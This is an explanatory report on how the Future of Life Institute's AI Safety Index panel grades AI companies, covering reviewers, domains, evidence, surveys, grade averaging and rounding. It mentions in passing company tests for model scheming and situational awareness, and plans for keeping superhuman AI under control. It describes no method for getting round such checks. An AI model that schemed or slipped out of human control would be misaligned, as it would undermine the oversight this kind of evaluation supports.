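# How the FLI AI Safety Index panel graded AI companies

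## The index and the experts on its panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, a report card on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A panel of outside experts, the reviewers, grades each company from A+ to F in six subject areas, which FLI calls domains. The average across the domains determines the company's overall grade. The highest overall grade so far is a C+.

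The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of the index, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. It calls the last three Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, and now describes the index as biannual. The July 2026 edition was still the newest on FLI's home page in early December 2026.

FLI also campaigns on AI policy. In a 2023 open letter, it asked developers to pause training large AI models. TIME reported that the letter had 30,000 signatories.

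The index is meant for both AI companies and the public. In the full report on the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it aims to encourage responsible development by making companies' safety practices visible, praising the good ones and pointing out the weak ones. On the web page for the same edition, *AI Safety Index* (2024), FLI writes that it wants people to be able to tell "genuine safety measures from empty claims".

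In its two-page summary of the second edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explains that competition can push companies to put profit ahead of safety, so it periodically convenes a panel to improve their incentives. It is harder to establish whether public grades change what companies do. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who was then FLI's president, thinks they have begun to. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) reported his view that the industry was taking the index more seriously, though he is not a neutral judge.

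Some evidence suggests that the index influences companies. Since July 2025 FLI has published advice for each company on how to raise its grade. That month it told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By December 2025 both had shared details of their policies with FLI, and Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon. The companies may have planned these steps anyway.

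### The six domains

Each domain contains several indicators, which are single items of evidence, such as whether a company has a bug bounty program that pays outsiders to report flaws in its models. Reviewers grade each domain as a whole, not the individual indicators.

- Risk Assessment: how thoroughly a company tests its current flagship models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and whether it lets outsiders test them before release. Reviewers are to look at tests the company has carried out and disregard promises.
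- Current Harms: how the models behave today, which includes their scores on safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards hold up under attack, and how the company treats users' data.
- Safety Frameworks: the quality of a company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards.
- Existential Safety: plans and research for keeping AI that matches or exceeds humans under control.
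- Governance & Accountability: whether a company's legal structure commits it to putting safety before profit, and whether employees can raise concerns without being punished for it.
- Information Sharing: how open a company is about its models and their risks, which voluntary codes it has joined, and what position it takes on safety legislation.

FLI added Existential Safety on its own judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the full report on the December 2025 edition, acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject, but argues that the need to plan for such risks has become too pressing to leave it out.

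The headings have been fairly stable. In the first edition two of them had slightly different names, Existential Safety Strategy and Transparency & Communication. The contents have moved about more. FLI placed lobbying under Transparency & Communication in 2024, under Governance & Accountability in July 2025 and under Information Sharing from December 2025, so a company's governance grades before and after that last move rest on different material. Military use of AI was among the indicators in 2024, dropped out, and came back in July 2026 as a new indicator under Current Harms. The total number of indicators fell from 42 in the first edition to 33 in the second, then rose to 35 and 37. (FLI's two-page summary for July 2025 has 34, but the full report lists 33.)

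In its last two full reports, FLI describes Governance & Accountability as a measure of how openly companies share information, which is the subject of the other domain. This looks like an editing slip, because the indicators under Governance & Accountability still concern company structure and whistleblowing.

### Who does what

FLI chooses the companies and the indicators. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire they send to the companies, then arrange it by domain in grading sheets that include a grading scale. The reviewers read the sheets and give each company a letter grade in each domain, with brief reasons and recommendations if they wish. They decide how much weight to give each indicator. FLI then averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

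The reviewers assign the grades, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) strongly influences what they look at when they grade. The reviewers have some room to correct for this. In 2024, FLI encouraged them to draw on their own knowledge as well as the sheets.

The July 2025 edition departed from this arrangement in one domain. It included safety-framework grades from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, as Hardin (2025) disclosed in FLI's press release for that edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. From December 2025, FLI kept SaferAI's indicators, but its own reviewers did all the scoring.

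### The panel

Eleven people have served on the panel, four of them in every edition: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell.

| Edition | Number | Reviewers | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 | Bengio, Kasirzadeh, Krueger, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur, Russell | (first panel) | – |
| July 2025 | 6 | Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur, Russell | Hadfield-Menell | Bengio, Kasirzadeh |
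| December 2025 | 8 | Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Li, Maharaj, Newman, Revanur, Russell, Zeng | Li, Zeng | – |
| July 2026 | 7 | Krueger, Li, Maharaj, Revanur, Russell, Trager, Zeng | Trager | Hadfield-Menell, Newman |

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is among the most famous people attached to the index, but he and Atoosa Kasirzadeh graded only the first edition. FLI explained both absences in its full report on the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Bengio stepped back for lack of time, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replaced him. Kasirzadeh paused because of a family emergency and did not return for the next two editions. Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left by July 2026. In the full report on that edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI welcomes Robert Trager as a new member but gives no reason for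 either departure.

Several reviewers are computer scientists who work on making AI systems do what people intend. Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Krueger, at the University of Montreal, studies how to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI and was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute. Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and Sharon Li, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, works on the reliability of AI models in use. Maharaj, at the business school HEC Montréal, runs a lab on ecological risk and responsible AI.

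The others approach the subject from policy or philosophy. Newman directs an AI security programme at Berkeley and studies how to hold organisations accountable for the systems they deploy. Trager heads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and works on international agreements about technology. Yi Zeng is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation, and is the only one of the eleven without a post at a university or research academy.

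Tegmark, who is now FLI's chair, personally invited the first panel. FLI described the reviewers as volunteers in the first two editions. It preferred academics and people from nonprofits to people from industry, to limit conflicts of interest with the companies being graded, and has since repeated that it chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of such conflicts. Some reviewers have still had ties to industry. Kasirzadeh had earlier been a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind, and Trager regularly advises industry leaders. Such ties are not unusual in this field, where many specialists have spent time at the companies.

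Five of the seven members of the first panel came from just two institutions. Bengio, Krueger and Maharaj belonged to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Russell and Newman worked at Berkeley, and Krueger was also a member of the centre that Russell directs. People who work together may well share views about which risks matter most, and averaging their grades does less to cancel out individual leanings than averaging strangers' grades would. Later members from Wisconsin, Beijing and Oxford made the panel more varied, and FLI pointed to the broader geographic spread when Li and Zeng joined.

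### What the reviewers have said in public

Hardin (2024), in *AI Safety Index Released*, quoted three of the reviewers on the day the first edition came out. Krueger called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders predict AI could end humanity have no strategy for preventing that. Russell said that a lot of activity goes on under the heading of safety but that it is "not yet very effective". Russell argued that none of it provides a quantitative guarantee, and that such a guarantee may be impossible for systems that are giant black boxes trained on vast amounts of data, in which case the current technical direction is "a dead end".

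Bengio talked more about the grading than the results. He called such evaluations "an essential step in holding firms accountable for their safety commitments" and said they can also highlight good practices and encourage competitors to adopt them.

Maharaj similarly told TIME that companies with good intentions can easily mislead themselves if nobody holds them to account, so she wants independent oversight. She also thought some of the failings were easy to fix. Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta, which had all done badly on risk assessment, could simply adopt existing guidelines.

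Krueger and Russell complain about something that every company lacks, so their complaints cannot explain why one company ranks above another. Bengio's and Maharaj's remarks better fit a comparative grade, which can show a company that a rival has already done something it has not.

Russell has since put a number on his standard. In a statement quoted for the third edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), he asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, the level he says regulators require of nuclear reactors. Nobody outside FLI can see Russell's grades, but anyone who holds companies to that standard will find it hard to give them a good grade for Existential Safety.

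The comments on the July 2026 edition were no milder. On the edition's web page, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Russell objects that companies have backed away from earlier commitments to release new systems only with adequate safety measures. Krueger calls the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", but welcomes recent gestures by chief executives towards a coordinated slowdown. Apart from Maharaj's interview with TIME, all of these remarks come from FLI's press releases and web pages. FLI chose which reviewers to quote and may have left out any who were more positive.

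### Which companies the index covers

The index began with six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. FLI picked them in 2024 by asking which companies were likely to build the most powerful models by 2025, and included Zhipu AI so that the list would not be purely Western. FLI has since added one company per edition and dropped none.

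FLI added DeepSeek to the index in July 2025, after the company's efficient training methods had made it influential in China. For that edition, FLI looked for companies whose released models performed competitively on public benchmarks. This ruled out Safe Superintelligence Inc., which aims to build very advanced AI but had not released a frontier model.

For the December 2025 edition, FLI chose the companies behind the ten best-performing models on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, as of 8 October 2025. Alibaba Cloud joined the index. Meta no longer had a model at the frontier, but FLI kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in advanced AI research.

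For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose companies based on their ranking on the same leaderboard (by then called Arena) on 11 April 2026, their continued investment in frontier systems, and regional spread, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The French company Mistral joined as the ninth company and the only European one. DeepSeek had fallen out of the top ten but was kept for one more edition, as Meta had been. DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the cut-off date.

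FLI therefore starts from the leaderboard and makes exceptions. The exceptions so far seem reasonable, since a company that slips down the leaderboard for a few months may well come back, and dropping it would break the comparison over time. But the growth of the list affects how to read the results, because all three newcomers finished last in their first edition. An average across all the companies would have fallen each time even if no company had changed its safety practices.

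The index's regional coverage is also thin. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the three failing companies in July 2026 were one each from the United States, China and Europe. FLI concluded that inadequate safety is a global rather than a regional problem, but for Europe it based this conclusion only on Mistral.

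## How the evidence and the company surveys were compiled

The reviewers grade from evidence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collects and arranges for them. For the July 2026 edition, FLI emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April and gathered evidence until 3 June, when it sent the panel the grading sheets and survey answers. It published the grades in July. The first edition took longer to prepare. FLI collected evidence from 14 May to 27 November 2024 and published the grades two weeks later.

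The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025 for the edition it published on 2 December. FLI noted in the report that the evidence did not cover Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Half of the eight companies therefore had a newer model than the panel had read about.

### Choosing the indicators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the 42 indicators for the first edition using two criteria. Each indicator had to concern something that academics and policy specialists widely recognise as part of responsible AI development. It also had to reveal a meaningful difference between companies, one that FLI could establish from the available evidence. Many of the indicators came directly from other research groups' projects.

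The second criterion makes the sheets better for comparing companies, but it excludes anything companies don't disclose, however important. For example, the 2024 survey opened with a section on cybersecurity, including questions about penetration tests, background checks and guards at the office door, but none of the 42 indicators covered the companies' own security. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still could not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model), because they rarely disclose it. FLI looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, since a company might carefully test whether its model can hack other people and still have weak security.

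The list has changed in emphasis as well as length. Governance & Accountability had ten indicators in 2024, including board independence, business partnerships and the company's mission statement, and only one concerned whistleblowing. By December 2025 it had four, three of them about whistleblowing. Information Sharing grew from five indicators to ten over the same period. FLI also dropped some subjects, such as carbon offsets and how companies crawl the web for data.

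The last two editions are easier to compare because FLI kept every indicator from December 2025 and added only two in July 2026. One covers military use, and the other, under Current Harms, covers serious incidents involving a company's products and how the company responded.

### What a reviewer saw

The grading sheets filled 30 pages of the 2024 report and 85 pages of the July 2026 report, where they covered nine companies on each of 37 indicators. FLI publishes the sheets in full, so anyone can check what the panel read.

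In 2024 the sheet for each domain began with a list of indicators and a grading scale. Tables followed, usually with a column for each company and links to the sources, and at the end there was an empty row for the reviewer's grades and comments. For the first indicator under Risk Assessment, which concerns tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, the Future of Life Institute gave the panel roughly this information:

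| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biological risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Acting autonomously | Yes | Partial | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scheming or awareness of its situation | No | Only by an outside group | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manipulation or persuasion | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
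| Tested without safety filters | Yes | Yes | Partial | Cyber tests only | No | No |

The xAI column shows how much FLI's presentation can matter. It has a "No" in every row, but in the line for sources FLI wrote only that no risk assessment information was available. Further down the same sheet, FLI recorded from xAI's survey answers that the company had worked with two outside firms, Surge and Scale, on tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Reviewers therefore had to decide whether xAI had run no such tests or had run some and published nothing. Everyone who graded xAI in this domain gave it an F.

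FLI also coloured some cells in the 2024 sheets, either to show differences between companies or to mark a clear best or worst performer. The colours made a dense table easier to read, but they meant reviewers could see who FLI thought was ahead before forming their own judgments. They also encouraged reviewers to compare companies, when FLI had asked them to grade on an absolute scale.

The July 2026 sheets contain more explanation. For each indicator, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explains what it covers and why it is included, links to relevant research, and highlights anything that came from the survey. One indicator is whether independent experts get meaningful access to test a model before its public release. In 2024, FLI mostly listed who the testers were, including the British and American government AI safety institutes for Anthropic and a company called Hangzhou NetEase Literature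 Technology for Zhipu AI. Reviewers could learn little from such a list about the testers' independence, and in December 2025 they complained that outside evaluators were not truly independent. FLI changed the July 2026 survey to ask about each tester's financial ties to the company, any role in its governance, and how much the tester depends on it for business.

The 2024 report has two versions, both dated 11 December. In the original, the Future of Life Institute wrote that "Meta and Meta" offset their carbon footprints, and it later corrected this to Anthropic and Meta. The correction did not change the grades, and the grading sheet had the right information from the start.

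### Evidence from other organisations

FLI's staff do most of the research by reading the technical documents that companies publish with their models, along with research papers, policies, blog posts, interviews and testimony to governments. They prefer a company's own documents to second-hand accounts, but they also use press reports, which sometimes reveal practices that a company has not disclosed. They rely on specialists for several subjects.

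The biggest contribution comes from SaferAI, the risk management nonprofit whose grades FLI used in July 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still took its four Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI and drew on the evidence that SaferAI had collected. The indicators cover:

- whether a company looks for risks systematically
- whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds
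- whether its safeguards are comprehensive
- whether it is clear who is responsible for each risk and who oversees them

SaferAI knows this material well, and using its work probably gives the panel better evidence than FLI could assemble alone. However, SaferAI also publishes its own ranking of the same frameworks. The two rankings share indicators and evidence, so agreement between them only weakly confirms either one.

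For research on AI safety, FLI uses AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks what the leading companies do to prevent catastrophes. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, so FLI added later research and companies that the site does not cover. In 2024, FLI used a literature review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. FLI warned reviewers at the time that the number of publications is a crude measure.

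The AI Whistleblower Initiative, formerly OAISIS, is a nonprofit that helps people inside AI companies who want to warn about risks. It supported FLI's research on the quality of whistleblowing policies.

Much of the evidence on Current Harms consists of scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. FLI now uses two benchmarks from Stanford, one called TrustLLM, and a set chosen by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. These scores don't depend on what a company chooses to say about itself, but different benchmarks can give very different impressions, and the panel had to decide which to believe. One of Stanford's, AIR-Bench, measures how often a model refuses risky requests. In the scores FLI gave reviewers in 2024, Anthropic's model got 0.927 on AIR-Bench and Meta's got 0.587, but on TrustLLM they were almost level, at 0.757 and 0.731.

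The 2024 sheet had results from four outside tests, but three of them had no data for xAI or Zhipu AI. For OpenAI, the same three used GPT-4o, although FLI treated o1-preview as the company's flagship model.

Benchmarks also miss many kinds of harm. One reviewer in July 2026 objected that this domain is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Future of Life Institute agrees that its evidence probably understates the problem, because effects such as self-harm linked to chatbots and damage to education are hard to measure and compare.

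### Background on regulation

Since December 2025, the sheets have included a short account of AI regulation in China for reviewers who do not know it well. It covers binding national laws, local rules, voluntary technical standards, drafts and official guidance. The Future of Life Institute wanted to stop reviewers from judging Chinese companies by the norms of the United States and Europe, where companies largely regulate themselves and publish documents to show it. A Chinese company may have no public policy on a subject because the subject is already covered by law.

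The panel seems to have used this. The Future of Life Institute reported in December 2025 that reviewers had commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. This makes it unclear what the grades reward. People are safer if a company labels its content, whatever its reasons, but obeying the law is weak evidence of how the company would behave without it. By July 2026, FLI was saying that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own safety leadership.

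FLI also matched indicators to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in July 2026 it added state laws from California, New York and Illinois. It told reviewers to treat all this as context rather than a marking scheme.

### The company survey

The survey is meant to fill gaps in what companies publish. In the first survey, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked 85 questions in seven sections, and some questions required figures such as a company's budget for outside penetration tests. Only xAI and Zhipu AI answered. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed FLI to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to cooperate, even though not engaging carried a grade penalty.

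FLI later cut the survey to 34 questions. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about how companies use new models internally, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. (The text of the July 2026 report gives the total as 35, but the sections listed in its table of contents add up to 34.)

Participation has been better since then. In December 2025 five of the eight companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). In FLI's press release, Cumming said that five companies had taken part "for the first time". It was the first time five had answered at once, but xAI and Zhipu AI had both answered before, in 2024.

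The July 2026 survey also drew responses from five companies, this time out of nine. Meta joined the respondents, but xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, did not respond. Neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

In both of these editions, the five companies that answered took the top five places. Meta rose from sixth to fourth when it started answering, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh when it stopped. Answering probably helps a little, because it gives the panel more information and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators. But the rankings may overstate the effect. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, and Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework in the meantime. In July 2026 Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, and in 2024 the two companies that answered came fourth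 and fifth out of six.

In its 2024 survey answers, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no cybersecurity experts working on frontier AI that February. It also had no safety team yet, though it was starting interviews. Zhipu AI reported 50 safety staff, 48 of whom worked on controlling the content its models produce, which is a much narrower idea of safety than most of the index uses.

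FLI asked whether each company had an internal audit team to check its risk management. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, replied that he would "look around and go to various random meetings". In the grading sheet, FLI summarised this as Hendrycks attending various meetings "to oversee developments", which sounds much more organised. The reviewers also received the original answers, but one who read only the sheet would have got too favourable an impression of xAI.

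### Evidence that FLI cannot check

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has no power to inspect them and acknowledges that it can't independently verify their claims. It has to assume that their official reports are true, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved".

This applies to survey answers as much as to published documents. In 2024 Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it watermarked everything its models generated and had five researchers working on better methods. FLI found no public information about this, so it marked the claim as a survey answer and passed it to the panel, which could decide whether to believe it.

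Companies decide what to disclose, so FLI often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but says little about them. There is a case for giving both a low grade, because a company that tests its models well can usually say so easily, and the public cannot rely on precautions it doesn't know about. This argument is weaker for subjects such as security, where publishing the details could help an attacker.

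Journalists provide some check on what companies say. OpenAI once had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, with equity worth millions of dollars at stake. It admitted this only after Vox exposed it, and FLI put the episode in the 2024 grading sheet. But reporters cover some companies far more than others. For the same sheet, FLI had no information about whistleblower protections at Google DeepMind.

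## How individual judgements became one letter grade

Reviewers had about two weeks to grade for the July 2025 edition and ten days for the December 2025 edition. For the December edition, the Future of Life Institute sent out the grading sheets on 10 November and closed grading on 20 November.

Not every reviewer grades every domain. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) picked one group to grade Existential Safety Strategy and another to grade Current Harms. It invited everyone to grade the other four domains, though some kept to the subjects they knew best. At least four people graded each domain that year. FLI required at least three in December 2025 and mentions no minimum in its July 2026 report. Dividing the work this way lets people grade subjects they understand, but a low average in one domain could come from stricter graders as well as from weaker companies.

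### The grading scale

Because the grading is absolute, every company could in principle get an A. Each domain has its own scale. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers these two, shortened here except where quoted:

| Grade | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed understanding of all risks, with outside verification | Strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe from superintelligent AI |
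| B | Very rigorous, state-of-the-art testing in every risk area | Strategy will very likely prevent catastrophe |
| C | "Serious risk assessments effort with notable limitations" | Strategy will probably prevent catastrophe |
| D | Too weak to gauge the level of risk | Strategy might reduce some large risks |
| F | "Company has not seriously engaged in risk assessment" | No strategy, or a useless one |

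These scales differ in difficulty. A company can earn a C in Risk Assessment with a serious but flawed effort, while a C in Existential Safety requires a strategy that will probably work. The low grades in Existential Safety therefore come partly from the wording of the scale. That wording is defensible, since effort alone does not protect anyone, but FLI averages the grades from the two domains as if a C meant the same in both.

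Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, so one can base a Risk Assessment grade mostly on outside testing while another weighs all six indicators equally. In its July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges an "inherent tension" between this freedom and consistency, and says that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. A fixed formula would be more consistent, but someone, probably FLI, would have to choose the weights.

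### From letters to an average

FLI converts the letters into numbers with the American grade-point system:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The average of the reviewers' numbers is the company's domain score. The average of the six domain scores, all with equal weight, is its overall score. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.67 for Risk Assessment, 2.83 for Current Harms, 1.67 for Safety Frameworks, 1.57 for Existential Safety Strategy, 2.42 for Governance & Accountability and 1.63 for Transparency & Communication:

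(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) ÷ 6 = 12.79 ÷ 6 = 2.13

A C starts at 2.0 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic got a C.

The same calculation reproduces the 2024 scores of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but not those of Meta and Zhipu AI. FLI printed 0.65 for Meta, whose domain scores average 0.67, and 1.11 for Zhipu AI, whose domain scores average just under 1.13. Neither difference changes the company's letter grade.

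These are the overall results for all four editions:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
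| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

### Rounding down

FLI rounds each score down to the highest letter grade whose threshold it has reached. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04.

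Rounding down is reasonable, since a letter then means that the company has met at least that standard. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would have received a higher grade in July 2026: a B- for Anthropic, a C+ for OpenAI, a D for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and a D- for xAI and DeepSeek. Only Mistral would have failed. Two of the edition's most quotable results, that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, therefore depend on rounding down.

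The F band is much wider than the others. Every average below 0.7 counts as an F, so a company can fail a domain even if some reviewers gave it a passing grade.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives OpenAI a C+ with a score of 2.28 in the text of its July 2026 report, but the table on the same page lists a C. The C is correct under FLI's rules, and FLI also lists a C on the edition's web page.

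### How much the equal weights matter

For July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published letters for each domain but no domain scores:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
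| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

This makes the overall scores harder to check than in 2024. For example, FLI says OpenAI led Risk Assessment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in that domain.

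FLI does not publish results under other weightings, but its figures are enough to calculate some. Existential Safety lowers the leading companies' overall scores most. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 means its six domain scores total about 15.96, and its D+ in Existential Safety corresponds to a score between 1.3 and 1.7. Its other five scores therefore average between 2.85 and 2.94. Without Existential Safety, Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI would rise to a C+, and Google DeepMind would stay at a C.

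Giving Existential Safety double weight would change less, and Anthropic would still have a C+ and OpenAI a C. The order of the top four companies is the same in all three versions. A reader who thinks existential risk is too speculative to grade can therefore accept that order, but would give Anthropic a B-.

Among the lower-ranked companies, one domain can decide the order. In 2024 xAI finished ahead of Meta, by 0.75 to 0.65. Almost half of xAI's points came from Transparency & Communication, where it scored 2.23, the highest of any company, and Meta scored 0. Without that domain, Meta would have finished ahead, by 0.80 to 0.45. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers commended xAI for supporting SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law, but criticised it for sharing no information about its risk assessments. The domain's scale combined openness, lobbying and warnings about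 catastrophic risk in a single letter, so Elon Musk's public statements could make up for xAI sharing nothing about its own tests.

### The penalty and the bonus in 2024

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made one adjustment to the reviewers' grades in the first edition and planned another. Companies that "chose not to engage with the survey" lost one grade step in Transparency & Communication, according to FLI's report. FLI told reviewers about the penalty and advised them not to count participation a second time.

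xAI and Zhipu AI, which answered, escaped the penalty, and OpenAI is the clearest case for it. It is less clear from FLI's wording whether the penalty also hit Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had replied without answering the questions. For most companies it made little difference. A step on the scale is usually 0.3 or 0.4 points, which comes to 0.05 to 0.07 in the overall score. Giving that back would not change the overall letter of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

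Meta was closer to a boundary, needing another 0.2 to 0.3 points in any one domain to reach a D- overall, depending on which of the two totals is right. If the penalty removed that much, it lowered Meta's overall grade from a D- to an F. But it seems more likely that every reviewer had already given Meta an F for Transparency & Communication, in which case the penalty could not have lowered its score. The scale reserved an F for companies that try to block safety regulation and disparage concerns about catastrophic risks. The grading sheet recorded that Meta had lobbied against SB 1047 and that its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had called existential concerns "preposterously ridiculous".

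FLI told reviewers that it would hold industry leaders to a higher standard by adding a "⅓ grade step" to the averages of two smaller companies, xAI and Zhipu AI. After the grading, it dropped this adjustment for simplicity, and it says that dropping it did not affect the ranking.

FLI describes the size of the bonus in two ways, and its statement is true only for the smaller one. A third of a grade step is about 0.1 points, which would have raised Zhipu AI from 1.11 to about 1.21, still behind OpenAI at 1.32. Elsewhere in the report, FLI describes the bonus as "1/3 extra point", which would have raised Zhipu AI to 1.44 and into third place.

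The change of plan may also have left the two companies with lower grades than they would otherwise have received, an effect that no recalculation can show. A reviewer who expected FLI to make allowances for small companies had no reason to make any when grading. Later editions avoid this problem because FLI now says it expects the same of companies of every size.

### Disagreement behind the averages

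The July 2026 report from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) contains no measure of how far the reviewers agreed, so an average of C could mean that everyone chose a C, or that half the panel chose an A and the other half an F. FLI keeps individual grades confidential "to ensure candid assessment", according to its July 2025 web page. That is a good reason to withhold names, since reviewers may work with people at these companies or want to in future, but FLI could have given the highest and lowest grade in each domain without identifying anyone.

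Readers can still sometimes infer a split from the published averages. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI 0.35 each for Safety Frameworks. With four to seven reviewers using the letters on FLI's scale, that average is possible only if half of them gave a D- and the other half an F. All three companies had promised to write a safety framework, but none had published one. A D covered frameworks still in development, and an F covered companies with no plan for one. It looks as if only half the reviewers gave credit for the promise.

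In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers also differed on companies with no known whistleblowing record. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there either. All three got an F for Governance & Accountability. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, despite a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower who had reported a sexual assault. The grades may still be fair, because the domain also covers company structure and the quality of written policies, but the F does not mean worse conduct than the D- here.

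Reviewers may have applied the new indicator on military use unevenly. By FLI's account, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence work. Yet reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements". They may have considered it for the others without saying so. If the criticism lowered Anthropic's grade for Current Harms, the effect was small, because that grade still rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition.

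Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks also rose from a C+ to a B- in July 2026, even though one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its own framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The company had replaced a promise to pause development unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Reviewers still judged its framework the most detailed of the nine. Because the grade combines the quality of the document with the strength of the commitment, the B- alone does not show that the commitment had weakened.

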